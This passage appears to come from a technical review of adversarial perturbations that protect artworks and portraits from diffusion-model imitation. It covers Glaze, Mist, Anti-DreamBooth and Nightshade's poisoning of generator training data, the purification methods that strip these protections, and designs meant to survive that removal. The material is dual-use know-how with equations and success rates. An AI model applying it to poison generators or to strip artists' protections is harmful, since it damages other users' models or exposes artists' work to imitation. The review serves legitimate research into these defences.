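The weights $\theta^*$ are those that the opponent obtains by running DreamBooth, with its loss $L_{\text{DB}}$, on the altered photos. The protector wants a generator with those weights to do badly on the person's real photos. Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution by repeating four steps:

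1. Copy the current surrogate generator.
2. Fine-tune the copy on a few clean photos of the person.
3. Use PGD to adjust the perturbations on the photos due for release, so that the copy's noise-prediction error rises.
4. Train the surrogate itself on the newly altered photos.

The next round therefore starts with a surrogate that has learned from altered photos, as the opponent's generator will. The process took five minutes on a powerful graphics card. A simpler version, which used a single surrogate trained on clean photos, gave only slightly different results. The alternating version did better on one collection of faces and slightly worse on the other.

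The main tests covered 50 people from each collection, with four photos per person to protect. The table shows results for one collection, VGGFace2, when the opponent also had clean photos. The second column gives the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face. The third shows how closely the detected faces matched the person's real photos, with higher values for closer matches.

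| Altered photos out of four | No face found, % | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 7 | 0.63 |

Protection almost disappears when three of the four photos are clean, whereas the Glaze team reported high success with the same proportion. The two results use different measures, so they do not directly conflict, but they give less reason to expect that altering a few pictures will protect a person. On the other collection, CelebA-HQ, the detector still found a face in 69% of the pictures even when all four photos were perturbed.

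Forty participants looked at sets of six generated pictures of people from VGGFace2. Protective perturbations reduced the average number they considered good from 4.72 to 0.42, and the average number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked about as well against version 2.1 as those computed on 2.1 itself.

These perturbations were noticeable. At the default budget, the average LPIPS distance from the original photo was 0.21. The Glaze team had called changes at 0.2 clearly visible, though the two teams may not have computed LPIPS the same way. With a budget one-fifth as large, the distance fell to 0.01, but most of the protection was lost, and the detector failed to find a face in only 8% of the pictures.

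### Mist

Mist combines the two targets. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, raise the denoiser's error while moving the latent towards that of a target image $y$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \left( w\, L(x+\delta,\, \theta) - \lVert E(y) - E(x+\delta) \rVert_2 \right)$$

The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. Liang and Wu tested this mainly on Van Gogh's paintings with a budget of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's. The table shows precision in percent, so lower values mean better protection.

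| Objective | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90 | 88 |
| Encoder only | 4 | 26 |
| Denoiser only | 2 | 38 |
| Both, default weight | 22 | 10 |
| Both, a tenth of that weight | 2 | 4 |

Targeting the denoiser works best when the opponent doesn't change its weights, as in textual inversion. DreamBooth changes those weights but usually not the encoder, because retraining the encoder could alter the latents on which the denoiser depends. This helps explain why the encoder objective did better against DreamBooth. Combining the two objectives is reasonable for a protector who doesn't know which method the opponent will use, but the default weighting was not the best in either column. Each figure seems to come from only 50 generated images, and Liang and Wu found no consistent pattern as they varied the weighting.

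The target image also matters. Under DreamBooth, a black image was the least effective of four encoder targets, while a photo of a building reduced precision to zero. Mist uses a dense pattern made from its logo, partly because repetitive patterns survived cropping and resizing better. The black image's weak result fits the Glaze team's finding that PhotoGuard did poorly against style imitation. A blank target may be enough to spoil an edit, but it gives a generator little false information to learn.

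### Nightshade

Glaze and Mist protect pictures from someone who fine-tunes a generator on them. Nightshade, by Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), is instead designed to damage a general-purpose generator for all its users. A generator trained on its altered pictures learns a false meaning for a concept, so that a request for a dog produces a cat, for example. Its designers meant it to deter companies from scraping pictures without permission.

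To influence how a generator depicts a concept, a protector has to outweigh only the training pictures related to that concept, which are usually a small share of the total. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, and more than 92% of concepts appear in less than 0.04% each.

The simplest method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. About 1,000 of these corrupted a concept more than 90% of the time, but a company can easily detect the mismatch. Nightshade hides it in four steps. It first selects captions that are strongly about dogs, according to the generator's text encoder. It then uses the generator to make typical pictures of cats, called anchors. Next, it finds the real dog photo that belongs to each caption. Finally, it perturbs that photo so that its features match those of an anchor:

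$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta) - F(x_{\text{cat}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0\right)$$

Here $F$ is the generator's image encoder. The expression is the same as the one for Glaze except for the target. Glaze uses a copy of the same picture in another style, while Nightshade uses a picture of something else. To people, the altered photo still shows a dog and matches its caption.

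Nightshade chooses captions and anchors that make each picture more effective. Ordinary photos of dogs vary so much that their effects on the generator's weights partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all change the weights in nearly the same direction. In tests, Glaze needed about 800 pictures to poison each concept.

The Nightshade paper reports tests on 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). The tests used one small generator trained from scratch on a million captioned images and three existing generators updated with 100,000 images each. A classifier checked whether the outputs showed the requested concept. With 50 altered pictures in the training data, 70% to 80% of outputs were wrong. With 200, the share rose above 84%, compared with less than 8% for generators trained only on unaltered images. Nightshade still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time with 200 pictures when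 its perturbations were computed on a different generator from the one trained on them.

These results do not show that 100 altered pictures could corrupt any generator. If 0.1% of the captions in an update of 100,000 images mention dogs, the update contains only about 100 ordinary dog pictures, so 100 altered ones match them in number. For the small generator, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. The larger generators had already learned from an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept. If the same proportion held for a generator trained from scratch on that many, a protector would need almost 20,000 altered pictures for each concept.

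The damage also spread to related concepts. Altered pictures of dogs affected requests for puppies and huskies, and those aimed at "fantasy art" affected requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the quality of unrelated images dropped too, with FID rising from 15.0 to 39.6. Those 25,000 altered pictures would be a fifth of the training images if the update again included 100,000 ordinary ones. This could happen by accident only if many protectors contributed.

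### Styles, versions and generators

An opponent may not need to fine-tune a generator that can already imitate the artist's style. The Glaze team at the University of Chicago warns on its website that Glaze is "less or not effective" for styles already in base models such as Stable Diffusion XL and 3, including impressionism, Van Gogh's and some popular kinds of anime. This is hard to reconcile with the 93.3% success rate the team reported for historical artists, unless later base models have learned those styles much better than Stable Diffusion 2.1 had. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) say in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the tool is meant for current artists, whose work is less prominent in the training data. The warning also limits what Mist's tests on Van Gogh can show about Mist's value to a living illustrator.

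In November 2026, the University of Chicago's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page offered Glaze 2.2, whose announced change was support for newer graphics cards. The latest announced change to the protection itself came in version 2.1, after an attack published in June 2024 had worked well against Glaze 1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Version 2.0 had made the perturbation less visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

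Nightshade uses the same models as Glaze, according to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*. When version 1.0 came out, the news site The Decoder reported that the developers advised artists to always use both tools, applying Nightshade first, because Nightshade does not hide an artist's individual style.

The published results for all six tools come from generators available by 2023. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing protections against editing fail on some newer editing models. A success rate measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 is therefore weak evidence of whether a picture is safe from the generators of late 2026.

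## How are the perturbations removed, and what protection is left?

The makers of Glaze, Mist and similar tools mainly tested them against opponents who used the altered pictures unchanged. An opponent can also clean the pictures first, which researchers call purification, or adapt the generator so that the perturbation no longer works. In most independent tests since 2023, one of these approaches gave the opponent most of what they wanted, sometimes using software older than the protection.

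### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

An opponent can use a diffusion model's ability to remove noise to clean a protected picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this method, DiffPure, to help classifiers resist adversarial examples. The opponent first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the protected picture $x+\delta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}}\;\epsilon$$

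The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. As in the training of a denoiser, $\bar{\alpha}$ sets how much of the picture remains.

The noise hides which version of the picture the opponent started from. If the opponent had added the same amount of noise to the original, the result would be centred on $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\,x$ instead of $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\,(x+\delta)$. A standard measure of how far apart two such distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is here

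$$\frac{\bar{\alpha}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\,(1-\bar{\alpha})}$$

The perturbation's effect shrinks towards zero as the noise grows. The model then fills in what is likely in an ordinary picture, which contains no protective perturbation.

The formula holds for any difference between two pictures, so the method also weakens the image's own detail. A faint brush texture with the same total size as $\delta$ fades at the same rate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off, in which too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content.

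*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a generative model that enlarges pictures and fills in sharp detail. The makers of Glaze had tested compressing pictures as JPEGs before upscaling them, and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the flaws from compression instead of removing them. It had been trained on pictures with random noise, however, so it could remove the added noise, and it removed much of the protection too.

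### Making the picture and the autoencoder agree

A latent diffusion model's encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. An ordinary picture passes through it almost unchanged, but a protected one may not, because its latent resembles that of a different picture. In one example from *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Monet painting protected with Glaze came out of the generator looking closer to Picasso's Cubism.

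IMPRESS uses this mismatch to clean the picture. It searches for a picture $x_{\text{pur}}$ that survives the autoencoder and still looks like the protected picture $x_{\text{ptb}}$:

$$\min_{x_{\text{pur}}}\ \lVert x_{\text{pur}} - D(E(x_{\text{pur}})) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{pur}},\, x_{\text{ptb}}) - \Delta,\ 0\right)$$

$E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder. The first term is the mismatch, and the second is a penalty like the one in Glaze, with a budget of $\Delta$ for the perceptual distance from the protected picture. The opponent solves this with PGD, the same procedure that protectors use, and does not need to know which tool altered the picture.

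Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 24 works by an artist, then measured how often a classifier ranked the artist's genre among its top three predictions for each imitation. It did so for 90.8% of imitations when the training pictures were unaltered, 42.5% when Glaze had altered them, and 87.0% when IMPRESS had then cleaned them. With a second classifier, the figures were 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. The Glaze team disputes the result, partly because it relies on classifiers instead of people.

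Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, reduce the same mismatch by changing the autoencoder and leaving the picture alone. Their method, Contrastive Adversarial Training, adds small trainable layers to the encoder and decoder and keeps the original weights fixed:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi,\,\Delta\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_{\omega+\Delta\omega}(E_{\phi+\Delta\phi}(x_a)) - x_a \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_a$ is a protected picture, $\phi$ and $\omega$ are the original weights, and $\Delta\phi$ and $\Delta\omega$ are the changes that the added layers make. Once the adapted autoencoder reproduces the protected pictures correctly, the opponent fine-tunes the generator with it. This avoids the loss of detail that comes with cleaning. But the opponent needs access to the generator's weights, so the method does not work through a company's online fine-tuning service. An opponent who uses such a service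 can still upload cleaned pictures.

Peng and colleagues chose the autoencoder after studying nine protections. All nine, including tools such as AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth that target the denoiser, moved a picture's latent further than random noise with the same budget did. The team also fine-tuned a generator on a single picture until it had memorised that picture. The generator reproduced the latents of protected pictures about as accurately as those of clean ones. The denoiser can therefore learn easily from protected pictures, but what it learns is misleading because the latents are wrong.

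The table shows results for models fine-tuned with DreamBooth on photos of five people from the VGGFace2 dataset. The score is the share of generated pictures that contain a face, multiplied by the faces' similarity to the real person, so a higher score means less protection.

| Protection | Ordinary autoencoder | Encoder and decoder adapted | Only decoder adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
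| Mist | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Glaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Adapting only the decoder helps much less, as expected if the damage happens in the encoder. Peng and colleagues give no score for unprotected photos, so the table does not show exactly how much protection is left. But the tools' scores, far apart at first, are close together in the third column, which suggests that little of any tool's effect remains.

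### Learning the perturbation from examples

Anyone can run Glaze or Nightshade on pictures of their choice to get pairs of clean and altered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used the same kind of access against Fawkes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train a network that takes a picture and outputs only the perturbation.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how this works. LightShed's encoder suppresses the picture's content, and its decoder draws an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat{\delta}$. LightShed then calculates the entropy of this estimate, which measures how varied its values are:

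$$H(\hat{\delta}) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the estimate that has the value $v$. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of two bits. An unaltered picture should produce a nearly blank estimate, so LightShed flags a picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimate from the picture.

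Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and none of the unaltered ones. A company could clean the flagged pictures or discard them. Discarding them would protect the generator but also keep the artists' work out of training.

Detecting a perturbation is easier than removing it. The LightShed team reports effective removal for several tools, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* found that LightShed did poorly against Mist. In the paper's user study, participants compared pictures from two generators, one trained on unprotected cat photos and the other on Mist-protected photos cleaned by LightShed. They preferred the first generator's pictures in more than 85% of pairs.

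Martin and colleagues examined why such perturbations are easy to detect. They found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade follow the picture's content and are strongest along the same directions and frequencies as its own patterns, whereas random noise is spread evenly. A network can learn this regularity. Some of it is probably unavoidable, since random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on a model.

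Applying one tool after another made the perturbation easier to detect, which is a problem for artists who follow the developers' advice to use both Glaze and Nightshade. A new version of a tool may also resist removal only briefly. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a removal network trained on pictures altered with Glaze 2.1. LightShed's project page offers the code only on request and for research, but the method needs only a copy of the protection tool and a collection of pictures.

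### A test with human judges

The most thorough test of protections for artists is the one by Hönig and colleagues. They tested three tools, Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, each at its strongest setting. The opponent either did nothing about the perturbation or used one of four methods:

- adding a little random noise before training
- DiffPure
- noisy upscaling
- IMPRESS++, a modified version of IMPRESS that also changes how the generator produces its images

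The test covered five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to feature much in the generator's original training data. For each artist, the team fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected pictures, then generated images for ten prompts with each. Crowd workers saw one image from each copy side by side. In one study they chose the better-looking image, and in another the image that better matched the artist's style.

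Five people judged each pair, so the success rate for one artist, one tool and one method is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 5} \sum_{\text{prompts}}\ \sum_{\text{judges}} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{judge prefers the image learned from protected art}\right]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A success rate of 50% means that no protection is left, because the two images are then equally good on average and judges choose each about half the time. Perfect protection would give a rate near 0%, because the image from the model trained on protected art would always look worse.

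Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40% against every protection tool. It did about as well on historical artists (42.2%) as on contemporary ones (43.5%), so it did not depend on the generator having already learned the style. DiffPure and adding noise alone also weakened the protections considerably. IMPRESS++ had no clear advantage, although it was the most complex method and the only one that needed access to the generator's internals.

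A rate of 42% means that judges chose the image learned from protected art in 21 of 50 comparisons. With so few comparisons, an artist's rate could fall between about 36% and 64% by chance even if no protection were left. The figures for the two groups of artists are based on more judgements and are both below 50%, so protected pictures are probably still slightly less useful to the opponent. The perturbation may have left traces, or the removal may have damaged the pictures.

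An opponent can also try all four methods and keep the best image for each prompt. For all three tools, judges preferred these images to those from a generator trained on unprotected art. This comparison favours the opponent, because that generator had only one attempt per prompt. But it is realistic, since someone imitating an artist can generate many images and discard the bad ones.

Protection varied widely between artists. Removal was least successful for artists whose styles the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. When all five judges preferred the image generated from unprotected art to the one generated from cleaned art, Hönig and colleagues often found that neither matched the style well, and that the image from cleaned art no longer showed the distortions that the protection causes. These artists were protected mostly by the generator's limits. The tools do not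 tell artists how well their particular style is protected, so these artists had no way to know this.

The judges were crowd workers, not artists. Most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools, although a few agreed that the imitations of their own style had succeeded. Crowd workers may miss differences that a painter would notice, but they may also resemble the people who buy illustrations, and an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies buyers.

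### What removal costs the picture

The Glaze team reproduced noisy upscaling and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of its tool and some effect on version 2.0. Its technical objection was that the added noise forces the upscaler to replace much of the picture with guesses, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's original detail.

How much cleaning damages a picture depends on its style. According to the Glaze team, faces, textured art and high-contrast art are damaged most, so an opponent who cleans them may lose the detail needed to learn the style. Pictures with flat colours and smooth surfaces lose less, which makes them more vulnerable. The team also found that cleaning works better on styles the generator already knows well, such as anime and cartoons, because the generator can supply the missing detail itself.

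This objection fits how the method works, but the human judgements suggest the damage matters less than the Glaze team implies. Hönig and colleagues asked about style and image quality separately and got very similar results, so the lost detail did not make the imitations much less recognisable on average. Ten artists are too few to show whether heavily textured styles are an exception.

The Glaze team released version 2.1 with extra resistance to noisy upscaling. As evidence, it published examples of detailed photographs, highly textured art and art with smooth gradients. It first used its own version of the attack, then added results from the researchers' code and acknowledged that this code produced better-quality images. It gave no success rates, so it is hard to compare 2.1 with the older version, against which noisy upscaling had a success rate of 40% or more.

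### Portraits and edited photographs

Removal also works on protections for portraits. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anti-DreamBooth and three later tools based on it. SimAC chooses more carefully which denoising steps to target, DisDiff disrupts the link between the prompt and the face, and HF-ADB puts stronger changes into fine detail. The opponent cleaned the photos with simple smoothing filters, DiffPure or GrIDPure. GrIDPure is a version of DiffPure that works on overlapping patches in several gentle rounds to preserve detail.

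The table shows the percentage of generated portraits in which a detector found no face. For unprotected photos, it was 13%.

| Protection | No cleaning | Simple filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| SimAC | 100 | 13 | 23 | 30 |
| DisDiff | 87 | 17 | 23 | 13 |
| HF-ADB | 13 | 10 | 17 | 26 |

Each figure comes from 30 pictures of one person, so a difference of ten percentage points is three pictures. For the first three tools, the drop after cleaning is much larger than that. The faces also resembled the person again. For Anti-DreamBooth, the similarity score rose from 0.19 to 0.50 after DiffPure, compared with 0.44 for unprotected photos. Simple filters raised it only to 0.31, so some protection remained against them.

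HF-ADB's perturbation was the hardest to remove, but it gave almost no protection even before cleaning, so a perturbation that is hard to remove does not necessarily protect the data.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,100 editing tasks with six protections, all computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its most successful cleaner, EditorClean, is based on an image editor that uses a transformer, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an older network design. The team trained EditorClean to remove random noise from ordinary pictures, using no protected ones.

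The table uses FID to compare edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals. A lower value means the edits are more alike and the protection has less effect.

| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 24.5 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
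| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |

EditorClean reduced the FID by 48% to 73%. The FID would not reach zero even without protection, because small changes to a picture also change the edit. For example, compressing unprotected pictures as JPEGs gave an FID of 14.4. After cleaning, the FID was highest for PhotoGuard and Mist, but it does not distinguish the effects of any remaining perturbation from those of details that the cleaning altered.

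These perturbations were already strong, with a budget of 16/255 and an average perceptual distance of 0.26 to 0.46 between the protected pictures and the originals. Many artists would not accept that much change to their work, so making the perturbations stronger would be a poor defense against EditorClean.

In the same tests, IMPRESS made the FID worse for five of the six protections. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to excessive noise and to errors that build up as the picture passes repeatedly through the autoencoder. Its good results against Glaze therefore do not carry over to editing.

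The protections transferred to Stable Diffusion 2.0, where they disrupted edits almost as much as on version 1.5. However, a perturbation may not mislead a generator of a different design, which can then produce a new copy of the picture without it. The opponent can edit that copy with any software, including the generator that the protector had prepared for. By contrast, when a perturbation fails to transfer to another classifier, the classifier gives the right answer but the picture still carries the perturbation.

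### General-purpose image editors

The opponent may not need a purpose-built cleaner. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* tested ordinary image-to-image models by giving them protected pictures and a short written request to remove noise. It covers eight case studies and six schemes, but only two of the schemes are protective perturbations in the sense used here: UnGANable, which is meant to stop people from manipulating photos of faces, and Mist, which protects against imitation. The other four are watermarks or similar marks, which help identify or trace a picture but do not stop a model from using it.

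The table gives the main result for each scheme, in percent. In the first two rows, a higher figure means the protection has failed. In the others, a lower figure means the mark has disappeared.

| Scheme | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0 | 77.8 |
| Mist | Imitations with Van Gogh among a classifier's three best guesses | 1.3 | 74.6 |
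| SIREN | Generated pictures traced to marked training data | 100 | 1.6 |
| PRC | Watermarks detected | 100 | 25.8 |
| Tree-Ring | Watermarks detected | 100 | 68.1 |
| VINE | Watermarks detected | 100 | 87.8 |

The open models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX produced all of these results except the one for Tree-Ring, which came from OpenAI's GPT Image 1. VINE resisted best because it puts its watermark into broad patterns instead of fine detail. But much of the mark sat near the picture's edges, and trimming less than 1% of the picture reduced detection to 6.6%.

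The editor's 77.8% matching rate for UnGANable is less impressive than it looks, because simple smoothing already raised the rate to 63.3%. The 77.8% also comes from the wording that worked best, and the average across wordings was 69%. For Mist, the editor did better than INSIGHT, a specialised removal method that reached 48.2% on the same measure, but the test used only 19 pictures. The editor removed much of the disruption but did not fully restore the style, as Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for just 4.1% of the imitations.

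More capable editors generally removed more. On UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 63.3%, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX reached 77.8% and 76.1%. GPT Image 1 was the strongest editor in the user study with cats. In more than 80% of pairs, participants thought that a generator trained on photos it had cleaned produced pictures that looked more like proper cats than one trained on the unperturbed originals. They preferred that generator's pictures to those based on LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs.

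GPT Image 1 probably redraws and improves the picture, since a cleaner that only removed the perturbation could hardly beat the clean originals. In the Tree-Ring test, its output looked slightly different from the original. Such changes do no harm if the opponent just wants a good picture of a cat, but they could matter more if the opponent wants an artist's individual brushwork, which the cat study did not test.

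The study included only one commercial editor, GPT Image 1, from 2025. The trend among the open models suggests that newer commercial editors would remove at least as much of the perturbation, but the study did not measure this.

### Weakening without an opponent

A picture can also lose protection when nobody is trying to remove it, because websites often shrink and compress uploaded pictures. In tests by Cao and colleagues, JPEG compression raised the second classifier's success rate on Glaze-protected art from 42.9% to 67.6%, and shrinking and re-enlarging the pictures raised it to 68.0%. The rate for unprotected art was 95.4%, so each operation undid nearly half of the protection by this measure. In the editing tests by Zhao and colleagues, compression reduced the FID by about half for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard but by only 9% for SDS.

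These figures are only a rough guide to what happens online. Both teams compressed the pictures themselves instead of uploading them to a social network, and Cao and colleagues used much heavier compression than most websites do. How much protection is lost on a particular platform would depend on how it processes images and on the protection tool.

Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary editing software can also remove the perturbation. Someone may open a protected photo just to tidy up the background, using an editor whose model differs from the protector's surrogate. If the editor rebuilds the whole picture, the saved version may no longer contain the perturbation, and anyone who finds it online can use it like an unprotected photo.

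## Can a perturbation be made to survive removal?

After purification defeated the early tools, researchers began to design perturbations that would survive it. Several of these did better than older tools in their designers' tests, but the tests of AntiPure and HAAD, two protections from 2025, did not include removal methods adapted to them. A general argument holds that no perturbation can work against every possible model, though it does not show how long one might last in practice.

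### Preparing for random changes

A protector can prepare for blur by computing the gradient through it, as Oh and colleagues did in 2017. If the opponent's processing is unknown, the protector can average over many random choices:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\left(g_k(x+\delta)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Each $g_k$ is a randomly drawn transformation, such as a blur or a crop, and $L$ is the loss that the protector wants to raise. Researchers call averaging the loss over these draws "expectation over transformation". A perturbation that depends on the exact position of every pixel raises the loss for only a few of the draws, so averaging favours perturbations that work for most of them.

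In *MetaCloak*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used this method with several surrogate generators at different stages of fine-tuning to protect photos of people from DreamBooth. Their perturbations also disrupted Replicate, an online fine-tuning service whose internals the researchers could not access. But in *StyleGuard*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that MetaCloak fails against DiffPure and noisy upscaling. Both of these removal methods rebuild a picture's fine detail, and designing a perturbation to withstand blur and cropping does not prepare it for that.

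### Optimising through a purifier

The next step is to include the purifier among the transformations, but a diffusion purifier makes the gradient hard to compute. It passes the picture through a large network many times, and backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every pass. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) needed up to 25 gigabytes of memory for just five passes through a two-gigabyte model, on pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels. Over a long chain of passes, the gradient can also shrink towards zero or grow out of control. One method keeps memory use constant, but it does not shorten the computation.

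Purification is also random, so the same picture comes out differently each time. Yang and colleagues purified a clean picture and its perturbed version 100 times each, at two noise levels. The results varied far more from run to run than the two pictures differed before purification. A gradient from a single run is therefore unreliable, because it partly reflects the random noise in that run.

One common shortcut is to run the purifier normally but calculate the gradient as if it had changed nothing:

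$$g(x) \approx x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \approx I$$

Here $g$ is the purifier and $I$ is the identity matrix, which passes the gradient back unchanged. The approximation is reasonable for a mild blur or JPEG compression, whose output stays close to the input, but poor for a diffusion purifier, which redraws detail even in clean pictures.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much this matters for classifiers. They replaced the full purifier with one that takes only three denoising steps, few enough to backpropagate through, and averaged the gradient over five random runs. The table shows the percentage of perturbed pictures that still misled a ResNet-50 classifier after each purifier had cleaned them, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

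| How the perturbation was computed | Averaging filter | JPEG | DiffPure | ContrastDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a purifier | 31.4 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Short purifier, treated as changing nothing | 77.6 | 54.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Short purifier, with its actual gradient | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

DiffPure and ContrastDiff are both diffusion purifiers. The last row shows that a perturbation can survive a purifier other than the one the protector used to compute it, though this protection takes about 2.3 minutes per picture. The choice of surrogate purifier matters, because the success rate against DiffPure was only 7.4% when the surrogate was an averaging filter.

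The result is less useful for protecting art than it looks, because every purifier was paired with the same classifier, and the perturbations had been computed on that classifier. An artist doesn't know which generator the opponent will fine-tune, and has to spoil what the generator learns instead of changing a single label.

StyleGuard applies a similar shortcut to image generators. It adds a little noise to the protected picture, picks one random denoising step, and raises the prediction error of several surrogate purifiers and upscalers at that step, so the protector doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole process. Li and colleagues report that the protection survives DiffPure and noisy upscaling, including purifiers they had not used to compute it. Testing on unseen purifiers gives better evidence than testing on the same ones, but an opponent with a copy of StyleGuard could still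 train a removal method on its output.

### Two failed attempts

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* tests whether two of the schemes it defeated can resist its denoiser if the denoiser is built into them. For UnGANable, which protects photos of faces from manipulation, the image generator SDXL denoised the picture after every update of the perturbation, and the next update started from the cleaned picture. Of 17 photos whose protection the denoiser had already removed, only about three stayed protected with this change. UnGANable's objective stopped improving after four updates, which suggests that the denoiser undid the progress as fast as the method made it.

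The other scheme, SIREN, marks pictures so that their owner can later show that someone trained a generator on them. With the denoiser built in, 99% of the generated pictures could be traced before cleaning and none could be traced afterward.

The team concludes that such perturbations are hard to make, but these attempts were simple, and the first was very small. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a usable gradient through the purifier makes a large difference, so the failures are weak evidence that no better design could work.

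### AntiPure

AntiPure, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not try to carry an existing perturbation through the purifier. It tries to make the purifier damage the picture, so that the opponent fine-tunes on damaged photos:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) \rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

A purifier is harder to disrupt than Stable Diffusion. The usual diffusion purifier works directly on pixels, so it lacks the encoder, the weakest part of a latent diffusion model. When Yang and colleagues bypassed the encoder by perturbing the latents, the effect on DreamBooth was much smaller. The opponent also does not train the purifier on the protected photos, so the photos cannot corrupt it. And because the purifier adds only a little noise, the broad structure of the picture is already fixed when it starts, so AntiPure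 can disrupt only the fine detail.

The exact objective would again require the whole chain of passes, so AntiPure approximates it by repeating four steps:

1. Add a random amount of noise to the perturbed photo, within the range that the purifier uses, to get $x_t$.
2. Let the purifier's network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict that noise, and subtract the prediction to get an estimate of the clean photo, $\hat{x}_0$.
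3. Divide $\hat{x}_0$ into small patches and measure how much fine detail they contain.
4. Adjust the pixels with PGD to raise the combined objective below.

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, L_{\text{noise}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\bar{\alpha}_t - 1}\, L_{\text{detail}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t_{\text{err}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t) \rVert_2^2} \,\right]$$

$L_{\text{noise}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction error, and $L_{\text{detail}}$ is the measure from step 3. The factor in front of $L_{\text{detail}}$ gives more weight to steps with little noise, where the purifier determines the fine detail. The last term involves the step number $t$, which the network uses as an indication of the noise level. AntiPure runs the network both with $t$ and with a false step number, $t_{\text{err}}$, that stands for almost pure noise. The term grows as the two predictions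 become more alike, so raising it makes the network less able to adjust to the actual noise level.

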